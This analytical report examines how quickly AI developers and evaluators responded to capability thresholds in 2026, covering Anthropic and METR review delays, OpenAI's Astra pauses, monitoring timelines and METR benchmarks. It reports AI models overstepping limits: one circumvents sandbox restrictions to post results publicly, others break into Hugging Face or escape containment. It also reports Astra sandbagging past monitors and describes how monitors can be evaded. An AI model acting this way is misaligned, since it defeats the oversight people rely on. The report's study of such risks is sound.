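A 6x safety buffer would have had about five weeks left when METR published its review. That is too little time to build a new security system, though perhaps enough to stop a training run.

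Testing accounted for very little of the delay. Anthropic already had results for its July models when it finished the August report, and its private estimate was close to METR's later one. Even if it had started every test on 15 July, testing could have taken at most 30 days of the total.

Judgement took much longer. On 14 August Anthropic reported that it had not yet met the threshold, and 88 days later it announced that it had. It learned from newer models in the meantime, so deciding what the July data meant doesn't account for the whole delay. But Anthropic had no rule for an estimate so close to the threshold. If its policy had required it to act whenever a doubling was plausible, the sentence in its private report would have been enough to require action in August.

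METR also spent most of its 78 days on judgement, although it was investigating the company's pace in October as well as reviewing the July models. A narrower review did not appear much sooner. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three METR staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They called their review relatively lightweight and published it on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. The policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report.

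Anthropic published the report 30 days after the coverage date, the longest gap its policy allows. Anthropic's most important qualification, that it might already have exceeded a factor of 2, did not become public until METR's review 83 days later.

More frequent reports would have shortened the wait for a report covering models that Anthropic started using after 15 July, but they would not have shortened either of these two delays. Under the current rule, the next regular Risk Report is due between mid-November and mid-February. With monthly reports, Anthropic would have had to reconsider its pace in September and October, with newer models each time, and might have reached its November conclusion sooner. But if every report also needed an outside review that took 83 days, METR would have had about three reviews under way at any time.

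Keeping evaluators inside the company permanently would save more time, because they would already know the data when a new model arrived. Anthropic began moving toward this in October. The qualification about a factor of 2 required no new tests or staff, so Anthropic could have published it in August. It allowed METR to publish it in November.

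## OpenAI's Astra model and the pause of August 2026

A week before Anthropic published its August report, OpenAI also had uncertain evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, but it acted at once. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with tighter security and a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, so waiting for confirmation would have delayed its response by 25 days.

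### What the tests found

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High. The company had released its first High model in February, so its models went from High to Critical in about six months.

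In August OpenAI cited only a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It gave details in September, first when it confirmed the rating and then in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had covered some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded with another it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. When experts tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, it broke through the protections of both.

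This is strong evidence, because an attack either works or fails. But such tests soon become too easy. OpenAI retired the two evaluations it had used to assess the High level because recent models scored too well for the results to be informative. A perfect score on ExploitBench also cannot show how far a model exceeds the test. OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench was more useful, because Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. The second version of ExploitBench uses flaws disclosed between June and August, so OpenAI cannot have finished that version long before needing it.

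OpenAI did not say in August how far Astra's training had gone. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, which suggests that most of the training was already over when it made the announcement. The pause covered internal activities, so staff must already have been using Astra inside the company. The evaluations therefore came before public release but after internal use had begun.

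Astra may not have been the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes several experts who thought those models already met the definition. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, added that the flaws in the July case might not satisfy the words "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not say at the time whether the models were Critical, and later called Astra the first model it had designated as such. If the critics are right, at least one earlier model had reached the threshold before OpenAI recognised that any had. The definition makes this hard to settle, because a company can always argue that a model has not yet broken into enough kinds of system.

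### Several pauses with different causes

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times, and only some of the stoppages followed from the Astra evaluations.

| What OpenAI paused | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | July incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | July incident | After two weeks |
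| The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Need for better evidence of alignment and a more secure environment | 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | Finding of 6 August | As staff moved each workload to a stricter environment |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it said that it had paused the reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's, after the July incident to make its training systems more secure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee told a security conference a few days before the Astra announcement that the company was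 deliberately slowing research. The evaluations therefore added to a slowdown that an accident had started.

The stricter environments isolate any program a model writes. They also place barriers in the network so that breaking into one service does not give access to the internet. OpenAI said on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move, and that it was moving safety and alignment work first. That order made sense because the largest run could not resume until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment. When OpenAI restarted that run ten days later, it still held back some smaller experimental runs.

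### Thirty minutes to an alert

Until July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the August finding, it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra.

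The system first checks the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces in one step. It passes suspicious cases to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. If a critical security boundary is at stake, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the work. Even if everyone meets these targets, a dangerous action could continue for an hour after the first detection.

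OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model, as opposed to updating its weights) takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of a computing cluster. Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference, monitoring would use 0.2/1.2, or a sixth, of its compute. If raw compute grows 3x a year, a 20% overhead on everything would cause a company a one-time delay of about two months.

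Stopping the run was the slowest part of OpenAI's response to an incident on 20 September. A research model gained limited internet access, and the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. By November, it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

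OpenAI changed its practices before it revised its 2025 framework. In November it described two safety reviews that a model and its safeguards must pass, one before the model moves from research to use by employees and one before public release. EconoTimes adds that OpenAI had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. The review before employee use closes the gap that Astra exposed, as long as employees do not use a model widely while it still counts as research.

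### Failures that no test was looking for

OpenAI knew what ability to look for in Astra. It had been less prepared for an earlier model designed to work on its own for very long periods. That model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known idea in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when a limited group of staff used the model, it behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

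In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment, then posted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, so the weakness in the restrictions had not mattered. In other cases, each action looked acceptable on its own, and the problem was visible only in the whole sequence.

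OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows an entire task and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before the July post.

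The pause could not undo the publication. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but participants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was evaluating on the same benchmark. The method had significantly improved performance on the benchmark, so one developer's AI had passed a useful research result to another's before anyone could intervene.

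Running the old evaluations more often would not have helped, because they did not resemble the long tasks on which the model failed. OpenAI found the failures by monitoring the model during limited use. This approach works when early failures are mild, as most of these were, and when a company keeps the first group of users small.

### How much time the warning gave

Under the baseline used earlier, effective compute grows about 1.2x in the 27 days between Astra's announcement and its release. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, it would grow about 2.4x. A 6x safety buffer would be enough in either case. At the tenfold speed-up, the buffer lasts 54 days, so a company that could respond in 27 days would have another 27 for the next test to start and finish. A response as fast as OpenAI's would therefore make frequent testing workable at speeds where the two-month response assumed in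 earlier sections would not.

But OpenAI had no buffer left, because it raised the alarm when Astra might already have reached the dangerous level. The High level could have served as an earlier warning. In the six months after its first High model, OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse with each release, but it built much of the isolation and monitoring for its own research only after July. If progress had been five times as fast, those six months would have shrunk to about five weeks, little more than the time from Astra's announcement to its release. At ten times the speed, they would have shrunk to 18 days.

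The response also took longer than the 27 days. Work on the research environments had begun after the July incident, and OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining. A company could not have produced that improvement from scratch in August. In tests that gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

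According to the system card, AISI also had limited testing time and could not complete its evaluations of Astra as an agent before release. It did assess whether Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, and found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing down its reasoning. If we count the response as lasting until 1 October, when OpenAI resumed work after the failed shutdown, it took 55 days instead of 27. This count is pessimistic because a different model was involved, but it would use up the entire 6x buffer at the tenfold speed-up.

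The government also had some warning, because OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. But Axios reported that the administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and that companies did not yet know how long a review would take.

### From hacking to AI research

OpenAI has also promised to halt development at the Critical level for self-improvement. The Astra case is evidence that the company will slow down, even to its own disadvantage, when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical level. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would recognise the level for self-improvement in time. Evaluators can demonstrate hacking ability with one working attack, whereas METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic and still had a wide range of estimates. If OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" standard to automated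 research, it might have to stop very early and stay stopped for a long time, because the Critical level would be so hard to rule out. Requiring stronger evidence before stopping would avoid false alarms but use up more of the buffer.

The safeguards apply less well to an intelligence explosion. Isolation and monitoring can stop a model from attacking other systems, but an intelligence explosion could come from research that the company itself has approved. A monitor that looks for unauthorised access would not flag a better training algorithm. OpenAI moved Astra's workloads to secure environments, which made them safer and allowed them to continue. To slow automated research, OpenAI would have to limit the research itself and give up much of the benefit of its best model. That might also slow its safety work, since OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

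Another difficulty is that a model can deliberately score low. In cybersecurity, Astra's high scores prompted the response, and a model cannot fake a working attack on a properly designed test. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI found that Astra had not reached even the High level, a finding that is reliable only if the model did its best. The system card describes an experiment in which OpenAI told models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a coding test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. The experiment did not test whether Astra would underperform without being told to.

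According to EconoTimes, OpenAI had rated Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in self-improvement by 18 November, 76 days after Astra's release. In cybersecurity, the step from High to Critical took about six months, and the same gap would put Critical self-improvement around May 2027. That date is a rough estimate, because the framework doesn't require the levels to be equally far apart in the two fields, and a model that speeds up AI research would shorten the wait.

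## METR's tests and the time it takes to build and run them

Evaluating models more often helps only if a company has a test that can still measure differences between its models, and can finish it before the next evaluation is due. METR's time-horizon suite is a useful example because METR has described how it writes the tasks, times people on them and runs them on models. Running the suite takes a week or two, but writing tasks hard enough for the next models takes much longer.

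### How METR builds and scores a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the first suite, which had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 were software tasks from HCAST, which take from a minute to about 30 hours. The last seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each meant to take an expert about eight hours.

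A task consists of instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, with a target of 30 times the original speed. METR favours such tasks because a computer can check the answer in moments.

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes four hours and another nine, it counts as a six-hour task. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

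METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes people t hours is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t = h, the chance is 50%. With β = 1, the model completes 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long.

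Tasks about as long as a model's time horizon are the most useful for estimating it. According to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the tasks shorter than four minutes, which is almost no help in determining whether its horizon is 10 hours or 50. METR therefore has to keep adding longer tasks as models improve.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. At first, the additions made estimates more precise, cutting the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6, which arrived in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I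 underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" about a month after its release. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The update of 20 November 2026

METR published results from harder tasks 28 weeks after that warning. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

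The new pace is about twice what Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to early 2025, when horizons doubled every seven months. It is weaker evidence that progress sped up during 2026, because the January suite already showed a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models released since the start of 2024. These figures depend on the tasks used, and the original suite gave 109 days for the same period.

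The 27-hour figure is also hard to compare with the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon in February would have reached almost 70 hours by November. Either the February estimate was too high, which its wide interval allows, or the new tasks are harder for models than old ones of the same length. A company that replaces its test while models are improving quickly has the same problem, because part of any change in the score comes from the new test.

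Two independent analyses suggest that outsiders should trust METR's trend more than its absolute numbers. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals just over four months of progress. The doubling time would also be wrong if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

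Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons was easy to achieve, unlike the recent growth.

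### Where judgement matters

METR also added open-ended tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who graded them considered none of them useful.

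Yet the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. The two results are compatible if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful enough for METR to run. The improvement within a year matters more for a testing schedule than the current failure, although METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

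Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured in their internal work with horizons extrapolated from METR's data and a general capability index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

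Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which is not a METR measurement, and part from staff who ask for things no model or person could do. But a large gap would be unsurprising, because METR's tasks need no background knowledge of a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. A task that takes 27 hours for someone new to the code might take an afternoon for someone who knows it.

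If Naam is right, the gap supports Charles Foster's view that success on such tasks is an early warning. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, which is more reassuring if it holds up.

### Writing the next suite

An estimate from early 2026 assumes that METR would need two timed attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. That comes to

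50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

which is more than Kwa and colleagues needed for their whole suite. The estimate puts the cost upwards of a million dollars for the timing alone. This looks about right. If only half the attempts succeed, as in 2025, and failures take as long as successes, then two successes per task need about 6,200 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR once paid developers in a different experiment, that is about $940,000.

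A million dollars is a small sum for an AI company. Time is scarcer, because models keep improving while METR writes the tasks. The table shows how a 27-hour horizon would change during that time.

| Time to build the suite | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Horizon when the suite is ready | Horizon if doublings took 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 48 hours | 86 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 86 hours | 270 hours |
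| 9 months | 2.5 | 153 hours | 860 hours |

A suite of 32-hour tasks would be out of date before it was finished, because at the current pace a time horizon of 27 hours grows past 32 in less than four weeks. To build a suite in six months and keep it useful for another six, METR would need tasks that take up to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

METR's record is closest to the bottom row. About ten months passed between the first suite and the enlarged one, and nearly ten more before the November update. METR was also doing other work, so a team working only on this could be quicker. But METR did not write the January additions from scratch. They were all HCAST tasks that it had left out of the first suite and that later passed its quality checks.

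In a reply under the forum post, a METR staff member wrote that MirrorCode, a benchmark METR made with Epoch AI, seemed to have been partly saturated while still in development. In MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs. Opus 4.6 reproduced a 16,000-line toolkit that Epoch AI thought would take an engineer weeks.

METR could hire more testers with more money, but that wouldn't help one person finish a long task sooner. Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours in a month, so a 600-hour task takes one person 3.6 months. If horizons keep doubling at the current rate, they will reach 600 hours in about 16 months, around March 2028. From then on, timing one person on one task at the frontier would take at least as long as the horizon takes to double. If doublings took 1.8 months, horizons would reach that point at 300 hours, in a little over six months.

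Other difficulties get worse as tasks get longer. Another reply in the thread says that METR spent several researcher-years collecting an incomplete set of human completion times for HCAST and RE-Bench. According to the reply, the cost of long tasks will probably grow exponentially while they become less informative, since most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not self-contained. At some point METR would do better to measure something else.

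### Running the suite and finding time for outsiders

Once the tasks exist, testing a model is fairly quick. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff set up access to the model and try it on a small practice set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then launch about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day, but in practice staff have to restart when the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. Software and people look for reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and several reviewers check the suspicious runs before anyone calculates a time horizon. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

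A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by only 9% in two weeks. Progress would have to be about eight times as fast for the horizon to double during a two-week evaluation. For now, how long a result takes matters far less than whether the suite contains hard enough tasks.

Evaluators also have to be available to do the work. In the summer of 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had published no time horizon, citing limited capacity. Testing an unreleased model takes extra work because METR must arrange secure access and deal with an unfamiliar interface. One to two weeks of work would have taken up about a quarter to a half of the 27 days between OpenAI's announcement about Astra and the model's release. AISI ran out of time for its tests of Astra as an agent during that period.

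When outsiders have little time, they depend more on the developer. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such a checklist takes much less time than a new experiment, but its value depends on how honest the company is and how well it understands its own model.

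### Can AI speed up testing as much as research?

AI will also speed up some steps of evaluation. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, and also let evaluators write tasks, run them and read the results ten times as fast, testing would keep up.

| Step | What takes the time | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Deciding what is worth measuring, then finding flaws in the scoring | Draft and debug many tasks; people still have to choose among them |
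| Timing people | Human working hours | Estimate the times instead, with some loss of accuracy |
| Setting up and running | Broken infrastructure and long runs | Fix most faults; a long run still has to finish |
| Looking for cheating | Reading long records of what a model did | Read nearly all of them, if the reader is trustworthy |
| Acting on the result | Deliberation by the people responsible | Prepare the evidence |

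The repairs that stretch a one-day run to two weeks are ordinary software engineering, which models are already good at. The length of the runs is a milder constraint. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent five times as fast would still need more than two days for one attempt at a 270-hour task. More chips would let all six attempts run at the same time, but would not shorten any of them.

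Whatever people still do sets a floor. Suppose, for illustration, that people's work accounts for 30% of a two-week evaluation and AI does the rest ten times as fast. The evaluation then takes

14 × (0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 5.2 days

Keeping pace with research that had become ten times as fast would require 1.4 days.

A defender of the reply could answer that research has human steps too, and that progress can't become ten times as fast until AI has taken those over. By then AI might be able to take over the human steps in testing. This is a good answer for the engineering of tests, but a weaker one for their design. Reinforcement learning improves models most where a computer can check the answer. A developer can check a new training method by seeing whether the next model improves, but nobody can quickly check whether an evaluation would catch a dangerous model. METR's November results fit this,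 because the same models that match skilled people at optimising code have not yet designed an evaluation that METR would use. AI is therefore likely to speed up research before it speeds up the design of tests, though the improvement since last year suggests the lag could be short.

Comparisons with people may be the hardest part of these tests to maintain. In August 2025, METR began an experiment to measure how much faster developers worked with AI than without it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data became unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken.

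A newer design avoids the first problem by comparing one model with another. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The test still takes each participant a full working day, but it doesn't have to get longer as models improve, as time-horizon tasks do. However, the pilot used only one task, with a measurable goal, so it provides little evidence about choosing a research direction. There is also a limit to how fast a script can run.

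METR could also stop timing people altogether. The forum thread mentions using AI judges, calibrated on tasks of known length, to estimate how long new tasks take people. That would save thousands of hours. But once tasks are far longer than any that people have completed, nobody can check whether the judge is still accurate, and an error in task length would make the measured time horizon wrong too.

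### Trusting the AI that does the testing

Models often know when they are being tested, and METR's 2026 progress report adds that they behave better when they know. METR has started to study whether models can tamper with evaluations, and has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance.

Such monitors have worked before. In 2025, an AI that reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This method depends on models reasoning honestly in writing. By September 2026, OpenAI's monitor was missing most of the errors that Astra was told to make on purpose.

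METR has also run an experiment in which agents pursued a hidden side task while working on an HCAST task, and a second model tried to detect the side task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. This makes it hard for a company to choose a model to test its newest one. An older model has a longer record of good behaviour, but it falls further behind with each generation. The newest model is strong enough, but it is as untested as the model it would be judging, and may be the same model.

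People can check an AI tester by rereading a random sample of its work. If the tester misjudges 2% of the records, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including a mistake. This works well against ordinary carelessness. But a tester acting to protect its successor would need to misjudge only the few records that decide the result. If it misjudged one record in a thousand, a sample of 150 would miss all the misjudged records about 86% of the time.

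## Proposals to replace the calendar

Testing more often would remove only one delay, because company staff would still have to interpret the results and act on them. Researchers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed four broader changes: tracking the pace of progress continuously, giving outside assessors permanent access, agreeing on safeguards and stopping points in advance, or slowing development until tests can keep up.

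### Tracking the pace of progress

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics covering how much companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is improving, and how well people can still oversee the work.

| Source of the data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; share of planted sabotage attempts that the company's monitoring catches; fall in the compute needed for a fixed score |
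| Staff surveys | Productivity gains from AI; AI's part in major decisions, such as which training runs to start |
| Daily operations | How researchers divide their time; defects in AI-written work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together because each has weaknesses. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the company probably needs more oversight than it has. Governments could collect the commercially sensitive figures confidentially. A company could also start an assessment as soon as a metric changes suddenly, rather than wait for the next scheduled one.

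The period over which the company measures a metric also matters. Chan and colleagues define gains in compute efficiency from one year to the next, so their metric would be slow to show an acceleration. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year and then begins to improve twice as fast. Six months later, the gain over the past year is 3^(0.5 + 1) ≈ 5.2x, which looks like a speed-up of 1.5x instead of 2x. A quarterly figure would show the full change after three months, though with more noise.

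In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. Mowshowitz quotes him admitting that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Cotra and Denain found from this record that loss fell seven times as fast after February 2026, at 0.156 a year compared with 0.022 before.

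An alarm based on this record could have gone off early. Suppose OpenAI had set it for the moment when loss was a full year ahead of the old trend, or 0.022 below it. From February, the gap between the old and new trends grew by 0.156 − 0.022 = 0.134 a year, so it reached 0.022 after

0.022 / 0.134 ≈ 0.16 years

or two months. That puts the alarm in April, four months before OpenAI's finding about Astra and seven months before it published the data. The exact date would have depended on when OpenAI finished pretraining a model, because loss gives no new information between models.

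The alarm would have shown that something had accelerated, but not that any model was dangerous. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, and nobody has established at what loss the finished model could automate research or break into a computer. Even general capability did not clearly speed up. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss departed from it. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, by contrast, capability growth sped up while loss barely moved. A company that tracked only one of these measures would have missed one of the two accelerations.

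Continuous metrics would also have missed an important failure at OpenAI. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company spent months training models that had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. A count of attempts to subvert research includes only those that somebody notices, so it could have stayed low throughout. Planting sabotage and measuring how much of it the monitors caught would have been more likely to expose the weakness.

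The best objection is that the pace can change for harmless reasons. nostalgebraist makes this argument about Anthropic, whose acceleration might have come from reinforcement learning instead of automated research. But an off-cycle trigger doesn't have to identify the cause. After a false alarm, the company runs one unnecessary assessment, while a missed acceleration could use up most of its safety buffer. This reasoning is convincing if the alarm only starts an assessment, but would be much less convincing if it halted development.

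### Keeping assessors inside companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. The first step of his plan was for companies to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like that of employees. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. It also proposed including them in a federal law and noted that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

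Permanent assessors would track a company's internal benchmarks, training plans and forecasts as they change. They could give their judgement to the company, its board or a government as soon as they reached it, and publish a fuller account later.

Anthropic thought it might already have doubled its pace, but the public learned this only from METR's review, 83 days after the company's August report. That wait was more than half of the 149 days that a 6x buffer lasts at the doubled pace. Assessors already inside the company could have reported its view within days, if the company had allowed it.

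That condition is the main weakness of the proposal. Salvaggio says that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that Anthropic commissioned its report and redacted the most useful evidence. "Commissioned" could mislead, since METR took no payment, but Anthropic did decide who came in, what they saw and what they could publish. An assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

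A law could remove much of this dependence by giving assessors a right of access and requiring that a government body receive the unredacted findings. It could also let assessors publish a short verdict on each capability threshold, such as "crossed", "plausibly crossed" or "not crossed", whatever the company redacts. A verdict that short would not help a competitor train a better model. Staffing also looks manageable, though few people have the necessary skills. METR's investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so permanent teams of that size at four companies would need about ten.

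Assessors can shorten the time it takes to reach a judgement, but they can't make a company act on it.

### Agreeing the response in advance

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research has proposed a way to prepare the response before a model reaches a threshold. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, argues that companies define their thresholds so loosely that observers can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. The replacement has four steps:

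1. Standards bodies break each dangerous ability down into "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that contribute to it.
2. Companies adopt the same list in their safety policies.
3. At set milestones in development and deployment, each company writes a safety case.
4. The company chooses its safeguards according to what the case shows and how much confidence it deserves, then updates its policy.

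A company could divide automated AI research into four tasks: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It might then promise, for example, to finish isolating its research computers before any model could do two of these tasks unaided. This would create a safety buffer without requiring anyone to estimate effective compute, but the buffer would be short if the next model could also do the other two.

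The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is working on thresholds specifically for self-improvement. Krystal Jackson, its director for AI security research, published the first part of a series in December 2026. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

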